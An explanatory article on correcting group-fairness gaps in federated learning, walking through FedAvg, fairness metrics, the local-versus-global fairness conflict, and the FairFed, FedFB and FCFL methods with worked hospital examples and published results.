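# Fairness corrections during and after federated training: accuracy, fairness and cost

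## Federated learning, group fairness and the two points at which a model can be corrected

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with several owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to a central server. The server combines them and returns the result for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They worked at Google and had phones in mind, which hold photos and typed messages that are private and often too large to collect. Hospitals face a similar problem, because privacy law makes it harder to pool patient scans and a single hospital may have too few labelled cases to train a good model.

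Some hospitals already train this way. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) connected eight German university hospitals and trained shared models on 8,104 cardiac CT images. An earlier federation, described in *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, joined 71 institutions to train a model that outlines glioblastoma, a brain tumour. These models locate structures in an image, whereas research on fairness mostly deals with yes-or-no decisions, so a simpler example is more useful here. A network of hospitals trains one model to predict from a chest X-ray whether the patient has pneumonia.

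### One global round of FedAvg

McMahan and colleagues introduced Federated Averaging (FedAvg), which remains the usual baseline algorithm. In a system of $K$ hospitals, hospital $k$ holds $n_k$ X-rays, and all of them together hold $n$. The symbol $\theta_t$ denotes the model's parameters at the start of round $t$. One global round goes as follows.

1. The server sends $\theta_t$ to the hospitals, or to a random fraction of them.
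2. Each hospital starts from $\theta_t$ and trains on its own X-rays, moving the parameters in whatever direction lowers its own average error $F_k$. A single step of this gives $\theta_{t+1}^k = \theta_t - \eta \nabla F_k(\theta_t)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
3. Each hospital sends its new parameters $\theta_{t+1}^k$ to the server. The X-rays stay where they are.
4. The server takes an average in which each hospital counts in proportion to its data, so that hospital $k$ has the weight $n_k/n$:

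$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{n_1\,\theta_{t+1}^{1} + n_2\,\theta_{t+1}^{2} + \cdots + n_K\,\theta_{t+1}^{K}}{n}$$

The next round begins from $\theta_{t+1}$, and the process repeats until the model stops improving. Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 X-rays and return the values 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for one parameter. The server computes 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.37. This is much closer to the largest hospital's value of 0.2 than the plain average, 0.57, would be.

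The weights make sense because, if every hospital takes exactly one step using all its data, the weighted average equals the step that training on the pooled X-rays would have taken. In practice, clients take many steps between averages because sending the model is the slow part. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone uploads at 1 MB per second or less, and found that extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronised one-step training. With many local steps, however, the average no longer exactly matches pooled training.

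FedAvg minimises the average error over all records, and its objective does not refer to groups of patients. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021) point out in *FairFed* that weighting clients by size can make matters worse, because if training at the large clients produces biased local models, the average exaggerates their contribution. One of their experiments uses US census data with 51 clients, the fifty states and Puerto Rico. California has 195,665 records and Wyoming 3,064, so California's update weighs about 64 times as much. The white share of the records ranges from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont.

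### Measuring the gap between groups

Group fairness compares how a model performs for groups that a sensitive attribute defines, such as sex, race or age band. (The word "fairness" has other uses in federated learning, among them equal accuracy for every client. That concerns the hospitals, whereas group fairness concerns the patients.) Let $A$ be the sensitive attribute, with values 0 and 1, let $Y = 1$ mean that the patient really has pneumonia, and let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the model flags it. Two rates describe the model's behaviour within group $a$:

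$$\mathrm{TPR}_a = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_a = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients whom it flags by mistake. Now imagine a model with these results on 500 women and 500 men:

| Patients | Women flagged | Men flagged | Difference in rates |
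|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.10 |
| Healthy | 40 of 400 | 120 of 400 | 0.20 |
| All | 110 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.18 |

The three measures in common use read this table differently. The demographic parity gap compares the rates of positive predictions and ignores who is ill:

$$|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)| = 0.18$$

The equal opportunity gap compares true positive rates only:

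$$|\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1| = 0.10$$

The equalised odds gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and in false positive rate:

$$\max\big(|\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1|,\; |\mathrm{FPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_1|\big) = 0.20$$

The abbreviation "EOD" means different things in different papers. Ezzeldin and colleagues use it for "Equal Opportunity Difference", as do Duan, Tian and colleagues (2024) in *Post-Fair Federated Learning*, but Zhou and Goel (2025) use it for equalised odds in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*. The imaginary model above would therefore have an EOD of 0.10 in one paper and 0.20 in another. "EO" is also ambiguous, standing for equal opportunity in Duan and colleagues' 2024 paper and for equalised odds in a 2025 paper with the same first author. Some papers also report signed differences, where a negative number means that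 the disadvantaged group does worse, while others report absolute values.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Even a perfect model can violate it. If pneumonia is more common among older patients, a model that makes no mistakes will flag a larger share of them, which demographic parity doesn't allow. A perfect model always satisfies equalised odds. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) defends demographic parity where equal representation is itself the aim, as it may be in hiring. For diagnosis, the case for comparing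 true positive rates seems much stronger, since a missed illness is the harm that matters most.

Such gaps can be large in real systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports tests of a chest X-ray model on 48 findings in the PadChest dataset. The rates of missed diagnosis for women and men differed by 24.1 percentage points for "multiple nodules" and by more than 5 points for 31 of the 48 findings. The model was not federated, so pooling the data does not by itself remove such gaps.

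### Two places to intervene

In-processing changes the training so that the learned model is fairer. In a FedAvg round, a hospital can add a fairness penalty or constraint to the error $F_k$ that it minimises on its own X-rays, or give one group's records more weight in that error. The server can also replace the size weights $n_k/n$ with weights that depend on how fair each client's results are. Both corrections act in every round, and the clients may have to send information about groups along with their parameters.

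Post-processing changes the outputs of the finished model and does not affect the training rounds. Hardt and colleagues described it as a "post-learning step", and it is attractive because a training pipeline that already works needs no changes. The imaginary pneumonia model, for example, might produce a score between 0 and 1 and flag every patient above 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 for women might raise the number of ill women flagged from 70 to 80, which would close the equal opportunity gap. It would also flag more healthy women, say 80 instead of 40. The equalised odds gap would then fall from 0.20 to 0.10, and accuracy over all 1,000 patients would drop from 79% to 76%.

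When a model gives only a yes or no instead of a score, Hardt and colleagues' method flips some of its answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the answer and the group. Both versions require the patient's group at the time of the decision, so the resulting classifier is attribute-aware. An attribute-blind classifier decides without that information.

Another approach, pre-processing, alters the data before training, for instance by resampling an under-represented group. What counts as post-processing is less settled. Zhou and Goel stretch the term to cover retraining a neural network's last layer after federated training, although this changes the model itself.

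Most of the literature is about correcting models during training. Salazar and colleagues found 48 works on group fairness in federated learning up to March 2025. They classify eleven under constrained optimisation, which builds fairness limits into the training problem, and only two under thresholding, which covers methods that adjust decision boundaries or outputs.

*FedFACT* (2025), which develops both in-processing and post-processing methods, argues for a division of labour between them. Training-time methods can remove bias from the model's internal representations but need more computation, whereas later corrections need little computation but have to take those representations as they are. If the scores barely separate ill women from healthy women, no threshold will fix that, and the error rates can be equalised only by raising more false alarms among women or missing more ill men.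 But Hardt and colleagues also proved that when the score is as accurate as the data allow, correcting it afterwards yields the best possible classifier under the fairness constraint. Whether in-processing is worth the extra effort therefore depends heavily on how good the federated model's scores are for each group before any correction.

### Fair at every hospital, unfair overall

With several clients, fairness can be assessed locally or globally. Local fairness means equal treatment of groups within each client's population, while global fairness means equal treatment of groups across all clients' populations combined. A hospital network may need both. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, note that the network has a legal duty of fairness to everyone it serves and must also ensure fairness within each hospital.

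One might expect that a model which is fair at every hospital is fair across the network. It need not be. Take two hospitals that use the same model. At hospital 1 the true positive rate is 0.9 for both groups, and at hospital 2 it is 0.5 for both, perhaps because older scanners there produce poorer images. The equal opportunity gap is zero at each hospital. Now suppose that 80% of the ill patients in group 0 attend hospital 1, against 20% of the ill patients in group 1. The global true positive rates are

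$$\text{group 0: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82, \qquad \text{group 1: } 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

and the global gap is 0.24. Neither hospital could detect it from its own records.

Duan and colleagues' 2024 paper derives the general formula in an appendix. Let $C$ be the client that a person belongs to. The global true positive rate of a group is an average of its rates at the clients, weighted by where the group's qualified members are. ("Qualified" means $Y = 1$; in the hospital example these are the ill patients, who qualify for treatment.) If every client is locally fair, both groups share the same rate $\mathrm{TPR}_c$ at client $c$, and subtracting one average from the other leaves

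$$\text{global gap} = \sum_{c} \big[\Pr(C=c \mid Y=1, A=0) - \Pr(C=c \mid Y=1, A=1)\big]\,\mathrm{TPR}_c$$

This is the signed gap. With two clients it reduces to a product, here (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.24. The gap is zero if client and group are independent among the qualified, meaning both groups' ill patients are spread over the hospitals in the same proportions. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the gap is also zero if the model has the same true positive rate at every hospital, since the differences in brackets always add up to zero.

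Duan and colleagues doubt that independence holds in the cases that matter. Race and neighbourhood are strongly correlated where there is a history of segregation, and people tend to use nearby clinics. The remaining option would be a model that works equally well at every hospital, which is hard to achieve when their patients and equipment differ.

A model can also pass the fairness test across the whole network but fail it at every hospital. For example, a model might have true positive rates of 0.8 for women and 0.6 for men at one hospital, and the reverse at another. If each hospital has half of the ill women and half of the ill men, the rate across the network is 0.7 for both sexes.

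### What experiments vary and what they compare

Heterogeneity is the degree to which clients' data differ in size, labels or group make-up. Researchers seldom have data from a real federation, so they usually divide a public dataset among simulated clients. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, introduced an adjustable way to do this. They drew each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. The Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ controls how much these proportions vary between clients. With a very large $\alpha$ every client has the same mix of classes, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero each client holds examples of only one class. On a ten-class photograph dataset divided among 100 clients, FedAvg's accuracy fell to 30.1% in the most skewed settings,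 compared with 86.0% for training on the pooled images.

Ezzeldin and colleagues adapted Hsu and colleagues' method to fairness by dividing records among clients by sensitive group instead of by class. For each value of the sensitive attribute, they drew the clients' shares of the records from a Dirichlet distribution. When the attribute is sex, a small $\alpha$ produces clients with mostly men or mostly women. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 may therefore describe quite different situations in different papers.

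Salazar and colleagues list heterogeneity among the causes of bias, but the evidence that more of it makes a model less fair is mixed. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, Ezzeldin and colleagues measured an equal opportunity gap for plain FedAvg of 0.174 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.180 at $\alpha = 5000$, where the clients are practically identical. Duan and colleagues (2024), also using Adult but with two clients, measured a FedAvg gap of 0.080 when the clients were alike and 0.320 when the sexes were completely separated. However, they resampled the records for each scenario, so the overall mix of sex and income may have changed too.

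The Dirichlet split may explain the flat result. If a group's records go to clients at random, the women at one client resemble the women at any other, and a shared model will have roughly the same true positive rate for women everywhere. The hospitals in the worked example differed in this respect. A low Dirichlet parameter on the sensitive attribute is therefore a weak test of the conflict between local and global fairness, and experiments that divide people by state or clinic deserve more weight here.

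Methods are compared on the gap that remains, the accuracy lost relative to FedAvg, and the messages and computing time required. A small gap means little without the other figures. A model that declared all 1,000 patients in the earlier table healthy would have no gap on any of the measures. It would also be 80% accurate, one percentage point better than the original, because 800 of the patients are healthy. When the condition is rare, comparisons need to include the true positive rates themselves as well as the difference between them.

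Duan and colleagues' 2024 paper measures cost by the number of rounds a method needs before the model settles, the time per round and the total time. Rounds require a lot of communication because the clients and the server exchange the whole model in each one. The larger of McMahan and colleagues' two networks for recognising handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters, which is small by present standards. At four bytes per parameter, it takes up about 6.7 MB, so each client needs roughly seven seconds per round to upload it at 1 MB per second. An in-processing method that needs hundreds of extra rounds repeats this upload in each of them. In Zhou and Goel's framework, each client corrects its own copy of the finished model, which adds no messages.

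## FairFed: weighting clients by fairness when their models are averaged

FairFed keeps FedAvg's cycle of local training and averaging but changes each client's weight in the average. Ezzeldin and colleagues published it at the AAAI conference in 2023, and later papers use it as a baseline more often than any other training-time method. It combines a new weighting rule with local debiasing, which is any correction a client applies to its own records or training. Clients may choose different debiasing methods or none at all.

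### One round with three hospitals

Training starts from FedAvg's size weights, $w_k = n_k/n$. In round $t$, each client tests the current shared model on its own records and notes its accuracy $\mathrm{Acc}_k$ and its equal opportunity gap $F_k$. The gap keeps its sign here, as the true positive rate for women minus the rate for men. The server obtains the same gap for all clients' patients together, $F_{\text{global}}$, and sends it back. Each client's distance from the global value then changes its weight:

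$$\Delta_k = |F_{\text{global}} - F_k|$$

$$w_k^{\text{new}} = w_k^{\text{old}} - \beta\,(\Delta_k - \Delta_{\text{mean}})$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{mean}}$ is the plain average of all the clients' distances. A client that is further from the global value than the average client loses weight, and one that is closer gains weight. The fairness budget $\beta$ sets how much. At $\beta = 0$ the size weights never change, and FairFed is the same as FedAvg. (Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the new weights still add up to one. FairFed also divides them by their sum, which matters only if an implementation has altered some of the weights along the way.)

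Suppose the three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 X-rays get these results, which are again invented:

| Hospital | Old weight | Ill women flagged | Ill men flagged | Local gap | Distance | New weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 200 of 400 | 370 of 500 | −0.24 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 280 of 400 | 316 of 400 | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 172 of 200 | 86 of 100 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

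Across the network, the model flags 652 of 1,000 ill women and 772 of 1,000 ill men, so the global gap is −0.12. The three hospitals' distances average 0.09. The distances for hospitals 1 and 3 are 0.03 above that average, so each hospital's weight falls by 0.03. Hospital 2's distance is 0.06 below the average, so its weight rises by 0.06. For the parameter on which the hospitals returned 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the server now computes 0.364 instead of 0.37. One round changes little, but the changes accumulate because each round starts from the previous round's hospital weights.

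Hospital 3 treats women and men equally, yet it loses as much weight as the hospital with the largest gap. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing rule, lists this among FairFed's structural limitations, since a badly biased client near the global value can outrank a fairer one. The rule makes more sense as a way of choosing whose local debiasing to rely on. Hospital 2 has roughly the same gap as the whole network, so its own correction should be about the right size for everyone. Hospital 1 has a gap twice as large and may overcorrect, and hospital 3 has no gap to correct.

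$F_k$ also describes how the shared model behaves on a client's patients, not how the model the client is about to send behaves. If a hospital has just trained an unusually fair model, its weight in that round does not reflect that.

### What the clients have to send

The server cannot simply average the local gaps. Weighted by size, the three gaps above average −0.171, which is well off the true −0.12, because the hospitals' shares of ill women and ill men differ from their shares of X-rays. Ezzeldin and colleagues instead split the global gap into one term per client:

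$$m_k = \frac{\text{ill women flagged at } k}{\text{all ill women}} - \frac{\text{ill men flagged at } k}{\text{all ill men}}, \qquad F_{\text{global}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k$$

The terms for the three hospitals are −0.170, −0.036 and +0.086, which add up to exactly −0.12. Each hospital knows its own numerators, but the denominators cover the whole network, so the server collects them once before training and sends them to the hospitals.

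FairFed does this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' messages. In every round, the clients first send their terms $m_k$ and their size-weighted accuracies, then their distances, and finally their weighted model parameters and the weights themselves. The four extra numbers per client are negligible next to the model, but each round now has three sequential exchanges instead of one, and each exchange has to wait for the slowest client.

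A client with no ill women, or no ill men, cannot compute an equal opportunity gap, so FairFed uses the absolute difference between the client's accuracy and the average accuracy instead, $\Delta_k = |\mathrm{Acc}_k - \overline{\mathrm{Acc}}|$. In a preprint, Ezzeldin and colleagues tried this on the Adult income data with two clients that had only women's records and three that had only men's. Reweighting the records locally had no effect, as expected, while FairFed reduced the equal opportunity gap by 27% relative to FedAvg. This reduction is weak evidence for weighting by fairness, because all five clients lacked a group and the weights therefore depended on accuracy alone.

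### Results on Adult and COMPAS

The main experiments use Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants from the news organisation ProPublica. The COMPAS task is to predict reoffending, with race, coded as white or non-white, as the sensitive attribute. Ezzeldin and colleagues divided each dataset among clients using a Dirichlet distribution on the sensitive attribute and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The preprint lists five clients for COMPAS, which trained a logistic regression for 10 rounds, and five or ten for Adult, which trained one for 20 rounds.

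They paired FairFed with three local methods. Reweighting makes under-represented combinations of group and outcome, such as women with high incomes, count for more in training. FairBatch adjusts how much each group contributes to the training batches, and FairRep transforms the input features before training starts. These are the equal opportunity gaps on Adult at $\beta = 1$, without their signs:

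| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 10 | α = 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.174 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 0.180 |
| Best local method with FedAvg's weights | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| FairFed with reweighting | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| FairFed with FairBatch | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| FairFed with FairRep | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.071 | 0.174 | 0.187 |

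Most of the improvement comes from local debiasing. At $\alpha = 0.1$, local debiasing with FedAvg's ordinary weights reduces the gap from 0.174 to 0.052, and FairFed with reweighting reduces it further to 0.017. Accuracy is 83.5% for FedAvg and 83.0% for FairFed with reweighting.

FairFed helped less on COMPAS, where FedAvg's gap was 0.065 at $\alpha = 0.1$. FairFed reduced it to 0.057 with reweighting, 0.048 with FairBatch and 0.037 with FairRep, while the best local method on its own reached 0.055. Ezzeldin and colleagues summarise the gains at this $\alpha$ as 93% on Adult and 50% on COMPAS, for a 0.3% loss of accuracy on both. The results in their table are somewhat weaker, with gains of at most 90% and 43% and accuracy losses of 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points.

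In the preprint, Ezzeldin and colleagues also tested FairFed with only some of the clients debiasing their data. On Adult, about 40% of the clients had to reweight their records for FairFed to beat ordinary FedAvg with reweighting at every client. Above 60%, it also beat reweighting based on statistics from the whole federation. They concluded that fairness-aware averaging is not sufficient by itself.

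### When every client has the same bias

If all clients have the same local gap, they are all equally far from the global gap, so the bracket in the update formula is zero and the weights don't change, whatever the value of $\beta$. More fundamentally, changing the weights only changes the mixture of the clients' models, and if all of these models disadvantage women to the same degree, a different mixture is unlikely to help. Reweighting should therefore help most when the clients differ.

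The Adult results mostly agree. FairFed with reweighting improves on the best local method by 0.035 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and by 0.001 at $\alpha = 5000$. The FairRep row shows the pattern even more clearly, since its gap with practically identical clients is 0.187, no better than FedAvg's. Ezzeldin and colleagues note that FairBatch is an exception. With it, FairFed still beats the best local method at $\alpha = 5000$, by 0.010 on Adult and 0.004 on COMPAS. These differences are small, and the table gives no spread across the 20 seeds, so they may be due to chance.

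But the Dirichlet split is a weak test here too, because it doesn't make the women at one client systematically different from the women at another. The local gaps would differ mainly because some samples are tiny. In one split in the preprint, at $\alpha = 0.1$, a single client holds 83% of all the records, with 29,839 men and 128 women. About 11% of the women in the preprint's Adult data have high incomes, so this client would have roughly 14 high-income women. A true positive rate near 0.5 estimated from 14 people has a standard error of about 0.13.

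FairFed may thus help at $\alpha = 0.1$ because it gives less weight to clients that have too few members of one group to debias properly. That is useful, especially when FedAvg would let such a client dominate, but it isn't the same as finding clients with different biases. Noise can also make FairFed less effective. In the preprint, FairFed generally did better with five clients than with ten. Ezzeldin and colleagues suspect that smaller local datasets made the reported gaps vary more, so clients that should have had equal weights got unequal ones.

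The census experiment with 51 clients is better evidence, since the states' populations really do differ. Local reweighting alone made the equal opportunity gap slightly worse, at 0.066 against 0.062 for FedAvg. FairFed with reweighting reduced it to 0.050, and accuracy went from 80.0% to 79.9%. FairFed's weighting therefore corrected a failure of local debiasing, as intended, though the gap was only 0.012 smaller than FedAvg's.

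The gain was far larger on a second natural split, in which Ezzeldin and colleagues used sensor data from nursing staff at a Los Angeles hospital to predict whether a person's stress on a given day was above that person's average. The three clients were day-shift nurses, night-shift nurses and nursing assistants, with 1,560 records in total. The gap between women and men fell from 0.199 with FedAvg to 0.064 with local reweighting and 0.004 with FairFed. However, the models predicted little, so removing the gap is a small achievement. Accuracy was 56.7% for FedAvg and 55.6% for FairFed, while always answering "not stressed" would be right for 53% of the records.

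### How much depends on β

Ezzeldin and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 5 on the Adult dataset, with five clients, $\alpha = 0.2$ and local reweighting. Larger values brought the equal opportunity gap closer to zero but lowered accuracy, by at most about two percentage points across this range. This suggests a smooth trade-off, but the formula gives reasons to expect problems in other settings.

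The update subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the client's size, so a small client's weight can fall below zero. If the distances in the three-hospital example stayed the same, hospital 3's weight would fall from 0.10 to 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and then −0.02 in the fourth round. At $\beta = 5$, it would be −0.05 after the first round. A negative weight pushes the average away from that hospital's model. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the standard implementation sets such weights to zero, which removes the client's model from the average even if the client serves most of a minority group that the correction was meant to help.

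The same $\beta$ also has a much stronger effect in a large federation. The average weight is 0.33 with three clients but 0.02 with 51, so at $\beta = 1$ a client whose distance exceeds the mean by 0.02 can lose the equivalent of an average client's entire weight in one round. Wyoming's size weight in the census data is only 0.002, so an even smaller excess could remove it.

In August 2026 Trivedi and colleagues published a retest comparing $\beta = 0$ with $\beta = 1$ on Adult and two credit datasets. Five clients trained a small neural network for 16 rounds, and the mix of both groups and outcomes differed between clients.

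| Dataset | Accuracy, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 1 | Equal opportunity gap, β = 0 | Equal opportunity gap, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.733 | 0.612 | 0.161 | 0.190 |
| Adult | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.209 | 0.150 |

German credit has only 1,000 records, and the clients' models fitted their own data so closely that every client reported a gap near zero. FairFed therefore had no differences to weight the clients by, even though the models did have a gap on the test data. On Taiwan credit, FairFed lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points without shrinking the gap, while on Adult accuracy and the gap both improved. The gaps are very uncertain, since there were three seeds and the standard deviation on Adult at $\beta = 0$ was 0.252, larger than the gap. When ten clients shared only the first two layers of the network, $\beta = 1$ lowered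 the gap on Taiwan credit as well, from 0.426 to 0.382.

This retest is also harder on FairFed than the original experiments. The clients did no local debiasing, they scored their own newly trained models instead of the shared one, and the server used the size-weighted average of local gaps instead of the exact global gap. The retest shows that the weighting rule can fail badly without local debiasing, but the complete method might not lose 12 points on the same data.

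*FedCF* (2025) covers two other settings, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, with eight clients on the Fitzpatrick dataset and weights based on demographic parity. It is about conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. Training the underlying model with FairFed did not keep that probability as even between groups as the guarantee required.

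Later papers use different values of $\beta$. Duan and colleagues fixed it at 1 in their 2025 comparison, whereas Zhou and Goel used 0.5 on COMPAS and 0.1 on Adult and two medical datasets. At 0.1, the weight of hospital 3 in the worked example would fall from 0.10 to 0.097 in one round. A FairFed baseline with a small $\beta$, few rounds and no local debiasing is therefore close to plain FedAvg, and a poor result may be due more to those choices than to weighting by fairness.

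## FedFB and FCFL: putting fairness into the training objective

FairFed's weighting helps little if all the clients' models have the same bias. FedFB and FCFL instead change what the clients learn. *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (Zeng, Chen and Lee, 2021) introduced FedFB, which makes some errors count for more in training until the gap across the whole network closes. *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduced FCFL, which limits the gap at every client and searches for an accurate model that meets every limit.

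### Why a fairness gap is hard to minimise

A client chooses the direction of a training step based on how the error responds to a tiny change in each parameter. A fairness gap usually doesn't respond to such a change. If a step raises an ill woman's score from 0.42 to 0.43, the pneumonia model still misses her and the true positive rate stays at 70 out of 100. The rate jumps only when a score crosses the threshold of 0.5. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a client can't use it to choose a direction.

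A gap is also hard to divide among clients. Average error has one term per X-ray, so each client can reduce its own part. A gap is the difference between the rates at which the model flags men and women across all hospitals, so whether flagging another man narrows or widens it depends on those rates at the other hospitals too. *FedFACT* calls fairness measures "non-decomposable, non-differentiable" for these two reasons.

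The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the quantity of interest. FCFL replaces the yes-or-no decision with

$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-h}{h}\right)^{10}}$$

where $h$ is the model's score. A score of 0.4 becomes 0.02, 0.51 becomes 0.60 and 0.6 becomes 0.98. The curve is steep around 0.5, so small changes there affect the measured gap. By 0.9 it is almost flat again, and patients whom the model misjudges with confidence hardly influence the direction of training. A gentler curve would include them but would resemble the real decision less closely.

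FedFB compares the groups' training losses instead. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Cross-entropy has a slope everywhere, but equal losses don't imply equal rates. Suppose two ill women have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two ill men both have 0.6. The average loss is 0.51 for both sexes, because 0.9 × 0.4 equals 0.6 × 0.6. But the model flags both men and only one woman, so the true positive rates differ by 0.5.

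Getting the surrogate below a chosen limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the real gap is below that limit. According to *FedFACT*, the mismatch also lowers accuracy and makes training less stable. Duan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that training-time methods "cannot precisely control fairness levels". A hospital network that needs a gap below 0.05 may have to train a model, measure its real gap, change the settings and train again.

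### FedFB: two nested problems

FedFB is a federated version of FairBatch, one of the local methods that Ezzeldin and colleagues combined with FairFed. It solves two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is to train a model for a given set of weights on different kinds of error, and the outer problem is to find the weights that make the resulting model fair.

For demographic parity, let $L'_{y,a}$ be the total loss on records with outcome $y$ in group $a$, divided by the size of the group, $n_{\star,a}$. Thus $L'_{0,a}$ measures false alarms and $L'_{1,a}$ measures missed cases. With women as group 0 and men as group 1, FedFB measures unfairness as

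$$F = \big(L'_{0,1} - L'_{1,1}\big) - \big(L'_{0,0} - L'_{1,0}\big) + \frac{n_{0,0}}{n_{\star,0}} - \frac{n_{0,1}}{n_{\star,1}}$$

where $n_{0,a}$ is the number of healthy patients in group $a$. If every wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, $F$ is exactly the men's rate of positive predictions minus the women's. The imaginary pneumonia model has 120 false alarms and 20 missed cases among 500 men, and 40 false alarms and 30 missed cases among 500 women. That gives 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, the same demographic parity gap as before. (The last two terms cancel because 80% of each group is healthy.) Zeng and colleagues prove the equivalence only for this way of counting. Training uses a smooth loss, and $F$ is then a surrogate.

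The two problems are

$$\min_{\lambda_0,\,\lambda_1} F(\theta_\lambda)^2, \qquad \theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{a=0}^{1} \Big[\lambda_a L'_{0,a}(\theta) + \Big(\tfrac{2n_{\star,a}}{n} - \lambda_a\Big) L'_{1,a}(\theta)\Big]$$

Each $\lambda_a$ can range from 0 to $2n_{\star,a}/n$. With equal numbers of women and men, false alarms in a group have weight $\lambda_a$ and missed cases have weight $1-\lambda_a$. Both weights start at 0.5, so the inner problem begins as ordinary training on the average loss.

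After a round, the server changes the weights according to the sign of $F$:

$$\lambda_1 \leftarrow \lambda_1 + \tfrac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2}}\,\mathrm{sign}(F), \qquad \lambda_0 \leftarrow \lambda_0 - \tfrac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2}}\,\mathrm{sign}(F)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, not the Dirichlet parameter. In the example, the model flags men too often, so $F$ is positive. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight on false alarms rises from 0.5 to 0.57 for men and falls to 0.43 for women. The clients' next models will tend to flag fewer men and more women. The step is the same size for a gap of 0.18 as for one of 0.001, so with a fixed $\alpha$ the weights end up moving back and forth around the balance point.

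For equal opportunity, FedFB moves weight between the ill patients of the two groups. If $p$ is the share of all records that belong to ill patients, $L_{1,a}$ is the average loss on the ill patients in group $a$ and $L_0$ is the average loss on healthy patients, the inner objective is

$$\lambda L_{1,1}(\theta) + (p-\lambda)\,L_{1,0}(\theta) + (1-p)\,L_0(\theta)$$

and the server raises the weight of whichever group has the higher loss.

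In the demographic parity version with two groups, each client needs to send only one number besides the model. The client computes its part of $F$ from its losses and the network-wide group sizes, and secure aggregation gives the server the sum. The client sends this number with the model, so a round needs one exchange, compared with three in FairFed. Zeng and colleagues also tried rounding each loss to 10 bits to reveal less about the clients, and FedFB still worked well on synthetic data. A client with no male patients can take part as usual, unlike in FairFed, because its terms for men are zero.

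Zeng and colleagues prove that, with two groups, the weights converge to their best values if the losses are convex, the step sizes shrink and there are unlimited rounds between weight updates. In practice they updated the weights in every round and trained neural networks, neither of which the proof covers.

### Training alone, together or on pooled data

Zeng and colleagues also compared three ways of training a fair model. In the simplest, each client trains its own locally fair classifier and the network averages the classifiers' outputs. In the second, the clients train one shared classifier with a fairness limit at each client, roughly as local debiasing with FedAvg does. The third, used as the benchmark, trains a classifier on pooled data with a single limit on the overall demographic parity gap. Under certain conditions, averaging separate classifiers leaves the largest gap, and only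 pooled training always reduces it to zero.

The assumptions are strong. Every client has the same, effectively unlimited, amount of data, with one numerical feature and two groups. The chance of a positive outcome depends only on the feature and rises with it. For the comparison between separate and shared training, the groups are also in the same proportions at every client. The main sufficient condition is that ordinary training would favour one group at some clients and the other group elsewhere, and the size of these differences must also meet a technical requirement.

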